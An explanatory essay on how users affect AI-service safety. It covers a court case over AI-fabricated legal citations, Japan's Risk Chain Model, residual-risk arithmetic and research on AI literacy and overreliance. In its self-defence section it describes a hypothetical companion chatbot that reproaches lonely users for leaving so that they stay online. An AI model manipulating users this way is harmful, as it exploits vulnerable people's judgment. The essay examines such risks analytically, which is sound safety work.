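# User-side factors in AI safety: literacy, awareness of AI, control and self-protection

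## What users contribute to the safety of an AI service

User-side factors in AI safety are the characteristics and circumstances of people using an AI service that affect how much harm the service does. Because of these factors, the same faulty output can affect two people very differently. They include whether people know they are dealing with AI, can judge its output, can stop or correct it, can resist manipulation, and can obtain redress when something goes wrong.

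Jacqueline Lacey's lawsuit against the insurer State Farm in California is a well-documented example. In April 2025 her lawyers, who came from two firms, had to file a brief about which documents State Farm could keep confidential. A lawyer at the firm Ellis George used several AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to colleagues at the other firm, K&L Gates. He did not tell them how he had made it, and they did not ask. They used the research in the brief, and apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. This account comes from the 2025 sanctions order by Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the Central District of California had appointed to handle disputes over evidence.

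Wilner read the same false citations. He wrote that they had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, so he looked up the decisions to learn more and could not find them. He did not know about the AI either until after he had ordered the lawyers to explain themselves. He avoided the error by checking the citations in a legal database of the kind any law firm can use. When he told the lawyers about the two citations he could not confirm, K&L Gates sent a new version the same day that removed those two but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors.

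Wilner struck the briefs, denied Lacey's side the documents it wanted, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100, most of it for his own time. Lacey owes none of that money, but she lost the motion even though Wilner found her clearly not at fault. The New York State Bar Association reports in *Beyond the Mirage* that hundreds of court decisions touch on AI fabrications, a count that leaves out any fabrications nobody caught.

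### The people and organisations involved

A user is a person who operates an AI service or receives its output directly, at work or as a consumer. The Ellis George lawyer plainly fits this definition, and the K&L Gates lawyers do too, because they worked from an AI-generated outline even though they never used the tools themselves. Wilner is a borderline case, because he received the AI's text in a document that other people had signed. An affected person is someone an AI output is about, whether or not they use the service. Lacey was an affected person because the output concerned her claim, and she bore the consequences of its faults.

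A provider is an organisation that supplies an AI system, and a deployer is an organisation that puts it to use. Here the providers are the companies behind the AI tools, and the deployer is the law firm. One company can be both, as when a bank builds a credit-scoring model and uses it on its own customers.

Two more terms describe what went wrong in the Lacey brief. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong or against one's interest. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures have taken effect. The tools produced false citations and the firms' own checks did not operate, so the remaining risk passed to the next reader.

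### The Risk Chain Model

The most detailed scheme for describing users' role in the safety of an AI service comes from Japan. Takashi Matsumoto, of the consultancy Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu and the University of Tokyo, and Arisa Ema, of the University of Tokyo and the research institute RIKEN, proposed it in a policy paper, *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* (2020). They compared ten sets of AI guidelines from governments and other bodies and sorted the recurring ideas by who or what could act on them. The University of Tokyo's *Risk Chain Model (RCModel) Guide* (2021), version 1.0, gives fuller definitions.

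The model has three layers. The AI system layer has 13 factors, such as the accuracy of the AI model and the balance of its training data. The service provider layer has 15, including fairness, system monitoring and clear communication with users. "Service provider" here means whoever runs the service for its users, so the term can cover both a provider and a deployer in the sense above. The user layer has the remaining 10.

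A risk chain is the set of linked factors, across the layers, through which a harm arises or is stopped. Matsumoto and Ema illustrate it with a fictional company that uses AI to screen job applications and treats one group unfairly. The chain starts with unbalanced training data and a model that generalises badly from it. The service provider then does not warn recruiters that the model tends to rate that group lower. Finally, a recruiter relies too heavily on the AI, does not expect the bias, has no clear procedure for correcting it, and makes an unfair final choice. In this example, every user factor belongs to the response stage, after prevention and detection have failed, but other chains can begin with the user.

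Matsumoto and Ema borrow the idea behind the chain from accident research and computer security, where engineers assume that each safeguard has gaps and use several so that a problem missed by one is usually caught by another. The later steps of the method, from listing risk scenarios to choosing countermeasures, apply this idea in an assessment.

One reason to count users among the safeguards is drift, the decline in a model's performance as conditions come to differ from its training data. For example, the kind of candidate a company wants changes from year to year, and a household's needs change when a baby arrives. Developers cannot fully prevent drift before release, but people who see the output every day are well placed to notice it.

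Users can also make a system worse. Matsumoto and Ema cite the chatbot that Microsoft took offline in 2016 after a user fed it discriminatory remarks and it began producing its own. Ordinary carelessness is probably a more common cause. In the University of Tokyo's *Case01 Recruitment AI* (2022), an expanded version of the hiring example, the model retrains every day on the pass or fail labels that recruiters enter, so a careless label soon becomes training data. The fictional company blocks the automatic update when test accuracy falls below an invented threshold of 70 per cent. This check would catch a sharp drop in accuracy, but it could easily miss a mistake that recruiters make consistently, because it tests the model against the same kind of labels.

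Generative AI has added a kind of misuse that harms the user without affecting the model. *AIリスク対策技術* (2026), a survey of techniques against AI risk by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), distinguishes misuse from malicious abuse. Its examples of misuse include bad decisions by people who believed a hallucination, which is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and excessive emotional dependence on an AI.

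There is little evidence that the model helps in practice. The eleven case studies on the page of the University of Tokyo's *AI Governance Project AI Service and Risk Coordination Study Group* are fictional by design. The Japanese technology company NEC tried the model in staff training in 2022. *Case Study of Human Resources Development for AI Risk Management Using RCModel* (Ito and Ito, 2024) reports, based on interviews with the four trainees and their mentors, that the trainees noticed risks they would otherwise have missed. This supports using the model as a checklist for thinking, but the trial did not measure whether services assessed with it harm fewer people.

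### The ten user factors

The guide groups the user factors under understanding, environment and action. Some of the English names are misleading, and the Japanese original, the University of Tokyo's *リスクチェーンモデル（RCModel）ガイド* (2021), often makes their meaning clearer.

Four factors concern what the user understands.

*User responsibility* means that users understand what they are accountable for, above all the final decision. In the University of Tokyo's *Case07 Loan Examination AI* (2022), the bank's loan officers must understand that the final judgment on a loan is theirs, whatever the AI recommends.

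The English definition of *human autonomy*, "understanding of autonomous decisions", is unclear. The Japanese wording more plainly describes it as understanding which matters one must judge for oneself. The University of Tokyo's *Case09 スマート家電の最適化AI* (2022) gives an example involving a fictional system that runs a home's heating, ventilation and appliances. A customer with two homes has to decide whether the two systems should share what they have learned about the residents.

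*Expectation* means understanding how accurate the service should be and which way it tends to err. The hiring case sets an invented target of 70 per cent precision, meaning that seven of every ten applicants the AI passes should get a job offer. A recruiter who knows this will treat a pass as promising but uncertain and keep interviewing carefully. The recruiter also needs to know that the figure doesn't cover the applicants the AI rejected, and that the company has too little data on them to tell how many it should have hired.

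*Effectiveness* here means understanding how the service affects the user, including its risks and the changes it brings to working habits, not how well the service works. For example, a driver who follows spoken directions for a year may notice their dependence on them only when the phone dies and they cannot find the way home.

The user's environment accounts for four more factors.

*User ability* covers the knowledge and skill that the service demands. (The guide's English diagram mislabels it "User Responsibility".) AI literacy is the part of this ability needed to use AI, judge its output and know its limits. For example, a student who asks a chatbot for books on a subject shows some AI literacy by recognising that it may invent plausible titles and looking each one up in a library catalogue.

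*Awareness* means knowing that AI is present in an interaction or decision. The matching measures are a visible label and a notice to the user. The K&L Gates lawyers had neither. The University of Tokyo case studies use the word more loosely than the guide does. In the hiring case, they treat awareness as including a recruiter's use of the keywords that the AI highlights as grounds for its decision, which is a matter of judging output. The narrow sense is easier to test, since a person can know that AI wrote a text and still not know whether to believe it.

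*Controllability* is the user's practical ability to stop, correct, bypass or reverse what the AI does. The University of Tokyo guide suggests keeping a working manual procedure and giving users a way to correct the AI's decisions. In the smart home, a resident can switch off the automatic control, or reset the model from a phone app when a birth or caring for an elderly relative changes the household's needs.

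*Limitation* here means technical or legal restrictions on the user that prevent improper use. For example, if someone in a hot room tells the smart-home app that it is "too cold", the app gives a warning and rejects the feedback.

The manufacturer has to build both the reset function and that warning. A factor therefore belongs to the user layer because of where it takes effect, regardless of who must do the work. This matters for the dispute over how much of the burden users should carry.

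The last two factors are actions.

*Proper use* means using the service correctly and for its intended purpose. In the smart home, this means keeping the sensors clean and answering questions about comfort honestly. For the bank's loan officers, it means labelling past loans correctly, because the model learns from those labels.

In the guide, *self-defence* means users protecting themselves. Its sample measures are making a complaint after suffering a disadvantage and coordinating in advance, which means that users and the provider tell each other beforehand about changes that will affect the service. The English version translates the Japanese for the second measure as "advanced collaboration on environmental changes". A resident who calls the manufacturer because the heating is working oddly is practising self-defence, and so is a customer who disputes an automated bill.

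Those measures suit a service that sets temperatures or scores loans. A person talking with a chatbot may also need protection from the conversation itself, so self-defence has to include resisting manipulation as well as claiming redress. Unlike persuasion, which relies on an aim and reasons that the listener can see and weigh, manipulation relies on a hidden aim or on weaknesses in the listener's judgment. For example, a companion chatbot might reproach a lonely user for saying goodbye so that the user stays online.

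### People outside the user layer

Matsumoto and Ema limit the third layer to "the direct users of the AI service", which leaves out some of the people the service affects. In the hiring case, the user is the staff member who reads the AI's verdict. The applicant appears under "Others" in the system diagram and as a data provider in the list of stakeholders. The service provider's duties include fairness to applicants, and the recruiter is supposed to make a fair final decision. But none of the ten user factors applies to the applicant, so the user layer does not prompt an assessor to ask whether a rejected applicant knew that AI had read the application or could contest the result.

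In the loan case, by contrast, the applicant types details into the bank's website and sees a score, an interest rate and a borrowing limit, so the University of Tokyo team counts the applicant as a "Consumer User" who can petition against the result. Even so, the service as specified gives the grounds for a prediction to the bank's staff, not to the applicant. The team classes loan and job applicants differently because only the loan applicant uses the service through a screen, although someone refused a job may have lost as much as someone refused a loan.

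The gap is more troubling in the smart home, because the user can be the source of the harm. In one risk scenario, a resident deliberately gives false feedback so that the system makes a housemate ill, and the University of Tokyo team notes that the service could assist domestic violence in this way. The resident is the customer who signed the contract, while the housemate is a separate stakeholder with no controls. Giving the resident more skill or control would make the housemate less safe, so protection has to come from the company, which keeps abnormal feedback out of the training data, stores a record of what users entered, looks for signs of malice and brings in its lawyers if necessary.

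An assessor can fix much of this by asking the questions about awareness, controllability and self-defence again, this time about the affected person. For the job applicant, the questions are whether they know that AI was involved in the decision, whether anyone can reverse it at their request, and where they can complain.

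## Estimating the risk that is left to users

A company that knows which user factors matter still doesn't know how much harm its users will fail to prevent. The Risk Chain Model helps with a five-step procedure: define the service's values and objectives, list the risk scenarios, draw the chain for each important one, choose controls, and assign roles. A control is any measure that reduces a risk, such as software, a company rule or a working habit. The University of Tokyo guide advises companies to go through the steps during a trial or in development, to have the controls working before launch, and to review them periodically because markets and laws change. The five steps don't produce an estimate of the residual risk, which requires a further calculation.

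### The five steps in the recruitment case

The fictional company in the hiring case begins with four objectives: to maintain or raise the standard of its hires, cut recruitment costs, serve the other companies in its group, and recruit fairly. These can conflict, since a recruiter who reads every application closely saves the company little money. Under the guide, the company should settle its priorities at this stage.

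The 70 per cent precision target also belongs to this step. It covers only the applicants the AI passes, so wrongful rejections may never be discovered.

In the second step, assessors identify what could prevent each objective from being met. Matsumoto and Ema suggest reviewing published guidelines and past incidents, then having people from different fields, such as technology, law and sales, discuss the possible risks. Assessors can start from *Classification of "Values and objectives" and "Risk scenario" of AI Services*, in which Matsumoto and Ema (2021) sorted the objectives and scenarios of 30 AI services with the help of experts.

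The University of Tokyo team lists 16 scenarios for the hiring case. In one, a stray punctuation mark changes the AI's output. In another, an employee runs the AI repeatedly to learn which phrases pass, then leaks them. The fifth scenario is the recruiter's overdependence on the AI. In a shorter version from 2020, Matsumoto and Ema rank seven scenarios by impact and likelihood. They place overdependence second, behind wrong predictions for applicants of a particular country, race, gender or age.

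In the third step, the assessors work out which factors, in what order, would let the scenario happen, and in the fourth they attach a control to each. The chain for excessive dependence has seven links:

| Layer | Control | Factor | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1. Make the predictions accurate enough | Accuracy | AI development department |
| AI system | 2. Output the grounds for each prediction | Interpretability | AI development department |
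| Service provider | 3. Disclose how well the model performs and how it decides | Transparency | AI development department |
| Service provider | 4. Display the grounds in a form that is easy to understand | Understandability | Human resources department that provides the service |
| User | 5. Understand the AI's performance and risks | Expectation, effectiveness | Recruiter |
| User | 6. Use the grounds as evidence when deciding | Awareness | Recruiter |
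| User | 7. Prepare and use a final selection process that covers the AI's errors | Controllability, proper use | Recruiter |

Three of the seven controls rely on the recruiter, whose dependence on the AI is the problem. A recruiter who has stopped reading applications will probably not study the highlighted keywords either. The final selection process seems the strongest of the three because the company can make it compulsory.

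*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at the job portal Jobindex, where recruiters assess the AI's recommended candidates, add others through manual searches, and keep final responsibility for whom the company contacts. The manual searches matter because they can find good candidates whom the AI left out, which recruiters could not do just by checking its list, however carefully.

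Matsumoto and Ema do not expect a company to put a control on every link. They would favour the controls that reduce the risk most, are easy to run and are worth their cost. One reason they give for leaving a link uncontrolled is that users may lack the judgment the control requires.

The fifth step collects the duties from all the chains and divides them among people and departments. The recruiter makes the final decision, examines the grounds for the AI's verdict and enters accurate feedback. The recruiter's department has to know how well the AI performs and rotate responsibility among its staff. Top management approves the controls and internal auditors check them. The legal department runs an internal reporting desk, but nobody is assigned to handle applicants' complaints. This gap is easy to miss in a list of 16 scenarios, and it matters once the calculation includes redress.

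### Prevention, detection and response

Matsumoto and Ema also sort the factors in their fairness scenario into three stages: preventing the fault, detecting it, and how people respond to it.

The same categories apply to the controls on excessive dependence. Better accuracy is prevention, because it leaves fewer wrong verdicts to depend on. The final selection process is mainly a response. The other five controls help with detection: the AI outputs its grounds, the company discloses and displays them, and the recruiter understands the AI's weaknesses and weighs the grounds.

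The seven controls give less protection than seven independent ones would, because the five for detection all depend on one recruiter's attention. If the recruiter is tired or in a hurry, all five can fail at once. Spotting a mistake also changes nothing unless the recruiter has a working way to overrule the AI.

### A simple calculation

Prevention determines how many harmful answers reach users, detection determines how many of those answers they notice, and response determines how many of the noticed answers they then stop from causing harm or put right. The figures in this example are invented.

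Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers, of which 2,000 would do harm if nobody stepped in. Users notice 40 per cent of these, or 800. They can avert 75 per cent of what they notice, or 600, so 1,400 harms occur. Redress, such as a refund or a reversed decision, makes good 10 per cent of those, which leaves 1,260. As a formula:

*harms left = harmful answers × (1 − share noticed × share averted) × (1 − share redressed)*

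Changing one figure at a time shows where effort pays off:

| Invented case | Harmful answers | Noticed | Averted | Left after redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,000 | 800 | 600 | 1,260 |
| Users notice 60% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 900 | 990 |
| Users notice everything | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 450 |
| Error rate halved | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 630 |

Raising the share of harmful answers that users notice from 40 to 60 per cent would be a remarkable result for a training course, yet it would remove only 270 harms, while halving the error rate would remove 630. To match that through noticing alone, users would have to notice about 87 per cent of harmful answers. Even if they noticed every one, 450 harms would remain, because users cannot avert a quarter of the harms they notice. On these figures it is better to fix the system, which is also the usual preference in safety engineering.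 Helping users could be the better choice in other cases, for example if nobody knew how to lower the error rate and a clearer undo button cheaply raised the share of noticed harms that users can avert.

The total also doesn't show how the harm is distributed among users. Suppose two equal groups of users each receive 1,000 of the harmful answers, and one group notices 60 per cent of them while the other notices 20 per cent. The average is still 40 per cent and the total is still 1,260, but the more observant group suffers 495 of those harms and the other group 765.

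Now suppose the company can raise average noticing to 60 per cent in either of two ways. It can bring the weaker group up to the level of the stronger, which leaves each group with 495 harms. Or it can raise the stronger group's noticing to 100 per cent, which leaves that group with 225 harms and the weaker group with the same 765 as before. Both give a total of 990, so a company that reports only the total would have no reason to prefer one to the other, and enthusiastic users are usually easier to recruit for training. An assessor should therefore calculate the harms separately for each group that might differ, such as older people, new staff or people using a second language.

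### Where multiplication fails

Matsumoto and Ema compare their layered controls to the checks that Japanese companies use against fictitious sales. Staff confirm the customer's credit when the order arrives, confirm at delivery that the goods exist, have the customer inspect them at billing, and later confirm the unpaid balance. If each check independently caught half of all fictitious sales, one in 16 would pass all four. But a fraudster who can forge one document can probably forge the next, in which case many more would get through. Multiplying the rates is safe only when the checks fail independently, which is often not the case with users.

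Errors differ in how visible they are and in how much damage they do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,600 of the 2,000 harmful answers are minor, causing one unit of harm each, and users notice half of them. The other 400 are grave, causing ten units each, and users notice none. Users still notice 40 per cent of the harmful answers overall, and 1,260 harms are still left. But when the formula is applied to units of harm, it gives 3,528 remaining out of the original 5,600, while the true figure is 4,500. Users have averted 30 per cent of the harms but only about 11 per cent of the units of harm.

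A hiring experiment suggests that this pattern is realistic. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. The white and non-white candidates had work histories of similar quality. Participants chose the two groups at equal rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. The lead author, Kyra Wilson, says in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people went along with the bias unless it was obvious. Each biased recommendation was for a plausible candidate, so the bias was often hard to notice in a single decision, and participants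 had little chance of seeing a pattern in only four rounds.

Users' capacities are also correlated. Someone who notices errors easily is often good at using the controls and writing complaints. Of the two groups in the earlier example, the observant one might avert 90 per cent of what it notices and get redress for 20 per cent of the rest, while the other averts 60 per cent and gets no redress. The averages across the groups would still be 75 and 10 per cent. The total would fall only slightly, from 1,260 to 1,248, but the weaker group's share would rise from 61 to 71 per cent.

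Finally, the share that users notice can depend on how good the AI is. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each person's real score in mathematics. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had an AI that they knew was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent, or practically always. Recruiters working alone spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75 per cent AI spent about ten seconds longer, and those with the 85 per cent AI spent no longer than those working alone.

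Recruiters did not make better decisions with the stronger AI than with the weaker one. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time alone, 75.4 per cent with the weaker AI and 74.4 per cent with the stronger one. The difference between the last two figures is not statistically significant. The weaker AI showed an advantage only on a measure that also counted recruiters' confidence, and the advantage was narrow. Collins doubts that the accuracy gap would replicate, but is more optimistic about the finding on time and effort. He also points out that the instructions praised the stronger AI more warmly, so recruiters may have relaxed because of the wording rather than the AI's accuracy.

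Inattention alone cannot explain why a better AI brought no gain. In the invented example, if users stopped checking altogether once the error rate halved, 900 harms would remain, which is more than 630 but still well below 1,260. The formula leaves out users who overrule correct answers. Dell'Acqua's recruiters must have done this often, because the stronger AI was right in 85 per cent of cases by itself, while the recruiters using it were right in only about 74 per cent. For a yes-or-no decision, that means they overturned more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

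The missing term can be large. The example has 98,000 harmless answers, and if users wrongly overruled 1 per cent of them and did harm each time, they would cause 980 new harms while averting 600. An assessor should count both. Collins concludes that humans should leave simple prediction tasks like this one to the AI. That makes sense if accuracy is the only aim, but less so in a real hiring process, where recruiters may know things the AI doesn't and a rejected applicant may want a person to answer for the decision.

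### Evidence for each number

Most first estimates will be guesses, and the priority is to replace the ones that matter most with measurements. To estimate the number of harmful answers, a company can have someone competent check a random sample from its logs. AIQMI's *WG2 2025 年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), a casebook from a Japanese initiative on AI quality management, recommends evaluating generative AI both before release and through logs from live use. It identifies the lack of clear criteria for judging free text as the biggest difficulty, and describes using a second language model to grade the answers. That saves labour, but a person still has to check some of the grades, or the second model's mistakes will end up in the estimate.

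The sample also needs to be large. If ten answers in a sample of 500 are harmful, the best estimate is 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 3.6 per cent. With the other invented figures unchanged, that would leave between about 600 and 2,300 harms. Changing the share who notice from 40 to 60 per cent makes a much smaller difference, so a company in this position should check more logs before it debates training. Some errors leave no trace in the logs. To find out how many good applicants its AI rejects, the hiring company would have to interview a random sample of rejected applicants.

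The best evidence of whether users notice errors is a test in which they do their normal work while testers plant errors of known kinds. Wilson and colleagues' experiment is a good template because it includes rounds without AI and rounds with unbiased advice for comparison. Its 90 per cent figure can't go straight into the formula, since a participant who picked a favoured candidate might have picked the same person anyway. The test should also use the service's real users. In Dell'Acqua's study, more experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the weaker AI and worse with the near-perfect one, so results from inexperienced users may not apply to experienced ones.

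Once the service is live, its logs can record how long users spend on each case and how often they overrule the AI. A drop in either is a reason to investigate. Neither directly measures whether users notice errors, because a user can notice an error and not act on it, or overrule the AI for a bad reason.

Measuring the averted share requires a different test, in which testers tell users that an answer is wrong and watch whether they can stop or reverse it before it takes effect. This separates people who miss an error from people who notice it but cannot find the right button, and the two groups need different help.

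Complaints are the natural evidence for redress, which the company can measure by dividing the number of harms it has put right by the number it estimates occurred. The number of complaints is a poor guide to harm because it includes only what somebody caught. Court decisions undercount AI fabrications for the same reason. Complaints may fall because the service has improved or because people have stopped noticing harm. In the hiring case, no one handles complaints from applicants, so a count of zero would mean very little.

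An assessor who is short of data has reason to be careful about asking a chatbot for the missing figures. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of language models' leanings on workplace questions, found that the models it tested uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring. It warns organisations not to rely on a model's own assessment when deciding whether to adopt AI for hiring. A wide range with an honest explanation is more useful than a precise figure from a chatbot.

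### Tests of the model itself

An assessment that misses the important scenario is inadequate even if its numbers are good, so it matters whether the Risk Chain Model helps people find the right scenarios. Apart from the fictional cases, the evidence comes from a workshop and the training trial at NEC. *Risk Framework for the Use of AI Services Driven by Citizens Themselves* (Matsumoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2023) describes the workshop, which involved 13 residents, workers and students in Kashiwa, a city near Tokyo. Over several months in 2022, the participants designed three services that used AI cameras, one of which recommended routes for walking dogs. With experts joining the discussions, they came up with 20 risk scenarios. They chose controls from a set of 47 cards and added some of their own, such as letting owners register a pet's breed and allergies.

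The local knowledge was useful. The dog-walking group raised the danger of leading dogs towards the many children who live in the area, and an AI governance researcher pointed out that the recommended routes would go out of date as the streets changed. But one of the model's creators helped judge the results. No group did the same work without the model, so the results may have come from the experts or the months of discussion instead. Matsumoto and colleagues caution that people who volunteer for such workshops tend to be unusually knowledgeable and motivated.

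In the Japanese edition of the article about the training trial, on NEC's website, the trainees' comments are more tentative than the English summary. One trainee said only that the method might make up for gaps in personal experience. Another found it useful as a flow chart of the work that also accounted for keeping the business running in an emergency.

Neither study compares the risks people predicted with the harms that later occurred. A better test would use services whose failures are already on record. Researchers could give assessors each service's pre-launch documents, have half the assessors use the Risk Chain Model and the other half an ordinary checklist, and count how many of the real failures each group predicted.

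## Testing and teaching AI literacy

Users' AI literacy partly determines how many harmful answers they notice, and an organisation can try to measure and raise it. *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) defines it as "a set of competencies that enables individuals to critically evaluate AI technologies", to communicate and collaborate with AI, and to use it as a tool online, at home and at work. Later researchers often cite this definition. Long and Magerko reviewed 150 documents, including research papers, university syllabuses and opinion polls, and identified 17 competencies, none of which requires the learner to write code.

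Six of the 17 bear directly on safety:

| Competency | What it lets a user do |
|---|---|
| Recognising AI | Check more carefully, or ask for a person, on finding that AI is involved |
| Knowing AI's strengths and weaknesses | Decide which tasks to give the AI and which answers to check |
| Knowing the human role in AI | Ask who set the system up and who can change its decision |
| Knowing that AI learns from data | Keep confidential material out of a chat, and label cases with care |
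| Interpreting data critically | Suspect that a model trained on past hires will repeat past bias |
| Understanding the ethical issues | Recognise unfair treatment or a loss of privacy as grounds for objecting |

The other eleven are mostly background, such as knowing that several disciplines contribute to AI. Some matter in particular services. For example, knowing what a sensor does would help the smart-home resident who has to keep the sensors clean.

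Long and Magerko wrote their list in 2020, before most people had used a chatbot. It has no entry for stopping or reversing what an AI does, or for resisting persuasion, and it mentions the difficulty of reporting an AI's errors only as an ethical issue to discuss. Some of the detail is also out of date, such as the claim that humans remained better at most tasks requiring creativity, emotion or social interaction. Teaching that now would lead people to underestimate AI, so it is more useful to teach them how to find out what a current system does well.

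### Self-ratings and tests

The easiest way to measure literacy is to ask people to rate themselves. *MAILS* (Carolus, Koch and colleagues, 2023) presents a questionnaire of 34 statements that people rate from 0 (hardly or not at all able) to 10 (almost perfectly able). The statements include "I can distinguish if I interact with an AI or a 'real human'" and "I can prevent an AI from influencing me in my everyday decisions".

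It is hard for people to rate themselves accurately on these two statements, even though the subjects, awareness and self-defence, seem ideal for a safety assessment. Someone who once mistook a chatbot for a person and never found out may still give themselves a 9.

Carolus and colleagues tried the questionnaire on 300 German-speaking adults in early November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The statements did not group together as the researchers had expected, so they dropped some and rearranged others until the statistical fit was good, and they call the result exploratory for that reason. They published no reliability figures for the questionnaire's own scales and did not compare people's ratings of themselves with test results. People who rated their literacy highly tended to like AI, with a correlation of 0.47 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one,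 so the questionnaire may partly measure enthusiasm for AI.

MAILS uses self-ratings because, in the psychological theory behind it, people's belief in their own ability helps predict whether they will try something. An employer could reasonably use it to find out which staff will take up a new AI tool, but would need a different measure to find out which staff will catch the tool's mistakes.

Other questionnaires have had mixed results. *Beyond Tool Adoption* (2026) cites a 2024 review by Lintner, who found that 16 published literacy scales generally had good internal consistency, although researchers had checked few of them across cultures or for measurement error. Thirteen of the 16 relied on self-ratings. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues gave the most cited scale they found, the 12-statement Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale, to 122 people in the United States.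 Answers were only weakly related in 47 of the 66 possible pairs of statements. Reliability was poor, the statements did not group as the original developers had reported, and the team discarded the scale.

The alternative is a test with right and wrong answers, such as *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024), which tests university students on generative AI. It has 20 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The team drafted 25 and removed five that failed to separate strong students from weak ones. In one question, an AI tool has summarised a research paper as finding that screen time goes with shorter attention spans in children. The student must choose what to do next: accept the summary, ask the AI for more detail, check the original paper, or have another AI summarise it for comparison. Asking for more detail and getting a second summary are plausible wrong answers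 because they feel like checking but still rely on AI.

The simplest score is the number of correct answers. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers corrected this score for guessing. Each question has three wrong options, so the usual correction subtracts a third of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. A student with 14 right and 6 wrong scores 12. Someone who guesses every answer can expect 5 right and 15 wrong, for a score of zero.

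GLAT's reliability, measured as Cronbach's alpha, was 0.80 among 355 students. Alpha estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between people rather than chance. A value of 0.80 is good enough for comparing groups but leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person. A student with an exactly average score could plausibly belong anywhere from about the 20th to the 80th percentile. The test is most precise for people somewhat below average and less precise for highly skilled people, so it would be a poor way to identify a firm's best reviewers.

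Some of the questions are weak too. One is based on the idea that a language model cannot summarise the latest market trends because its training data stop at a certain date, but many chatbots now search the web before answering. Another is about whether to restrict what generative AI can produce, and the scoring treats one of four opinions as correct. Anyone reusing the test should review the questions first.

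Jin and colleagues also compared GLAT with self-ratings in 83 students with medical, nursing or other healthcare backgrounds. The students took the test, rated their own skill with ChatGPT in a questionnaire, and then interpreted charts of how nurses had worked together in a simulation, first alone and then, with new data, with a chatbot's help. Students who scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) higher on GLAT scored about 0.22 standard deviations higher on the chatbot-assisted task, after allowing for skill with charts and for the unaided score. Students who rated their skill higher did slightly worse on the assisted task, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

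The GLAT result is the best evidence here for testing people instead of asking them to rate their own AI literacy, but it is modest and only just reached statistical significance. The chatbot's answers also contained no planted errors, so the experiment shows that students with higher scores worked somewhat better with a chatbot. This is only indirect evidence that they would catch its mistakes.

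### Literacy and good judgment

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, studied whether people know how well they have done with an AI's help. They had 246 people in the United States use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the law school admission test, sending it at least one message per problem. On average, participants got 13 right but believed they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7.

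At the end, participants rated their own AI literacy on the SNAIL questionnaire, which covers technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. None of the three ratings predicted how many problems people solved (correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.06) or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A higher rating in each area was associated with higher confidence.

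People who rated their technical understanding highly also overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21. It is safer to conclude from this only that feeling knowledgeable about AI is a poor sign of skill with it. Fernandes and colleagues go further and present the result as a paradox in which higher AI literacy goes with less accurate self-assessment, but the evidence is too weak for that. The correlation accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in overestimation, and the other two parts of the questionnaire showed no reliable link with it. People also rated their knowledge of AI after the task, so those who thought it had gone well may have rated themselves more generously.

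AI may not be the cause of the overestimation either. In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues offered money for accurate estimates and added a group without AI. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points, but the group using it overestimated its score by 3.8 points, about as much as the group without it (3.9).

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, generally found across seven studies that lower AI literacy went with greater willingness to use AI, although most people they polled expected the opposite. They measured literacy with tests rather than self-ratings, except in a comparison of countries. In one study, 234 undergraduates answered 25 questions about AI and then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Ten more correct answers went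 with a rating about half a point lower. Some 42 per cent of the students failed an attention check, but excluding them did not change whether the result was statistically significant.

Tully and colleagues attribute the greater enthusiasm for AI among people with lower AI literacy to a sense of magic. A chatbot's love poem may inspire awe in someone who cannot imagine how a machine could write one, and less in someone who knows about pattern matching. Consistent with this, people with higher literacy were keener on AI for tasks that did not seem to need distinctly human qualities. Distrust does not explain why they were otherwise less keen, because they thought AI more capable and feared it less.

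Being keen to use AI is different from relying on it too much, since a student who knows little about AI might use a chatbot for everything and still check every line. But if less literate people do take up AI faster, a provider that tests its service on a cross-section of the public will overestimate how well its actual customers can judge the output. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies may benefit from aiming AI products at people with lower AI literacy, and that explaining AI may reduce its appeal. A provider that took this advice would seek out users who are probably less able to protect themselves, and would have a financial reason not to teach them about AI.

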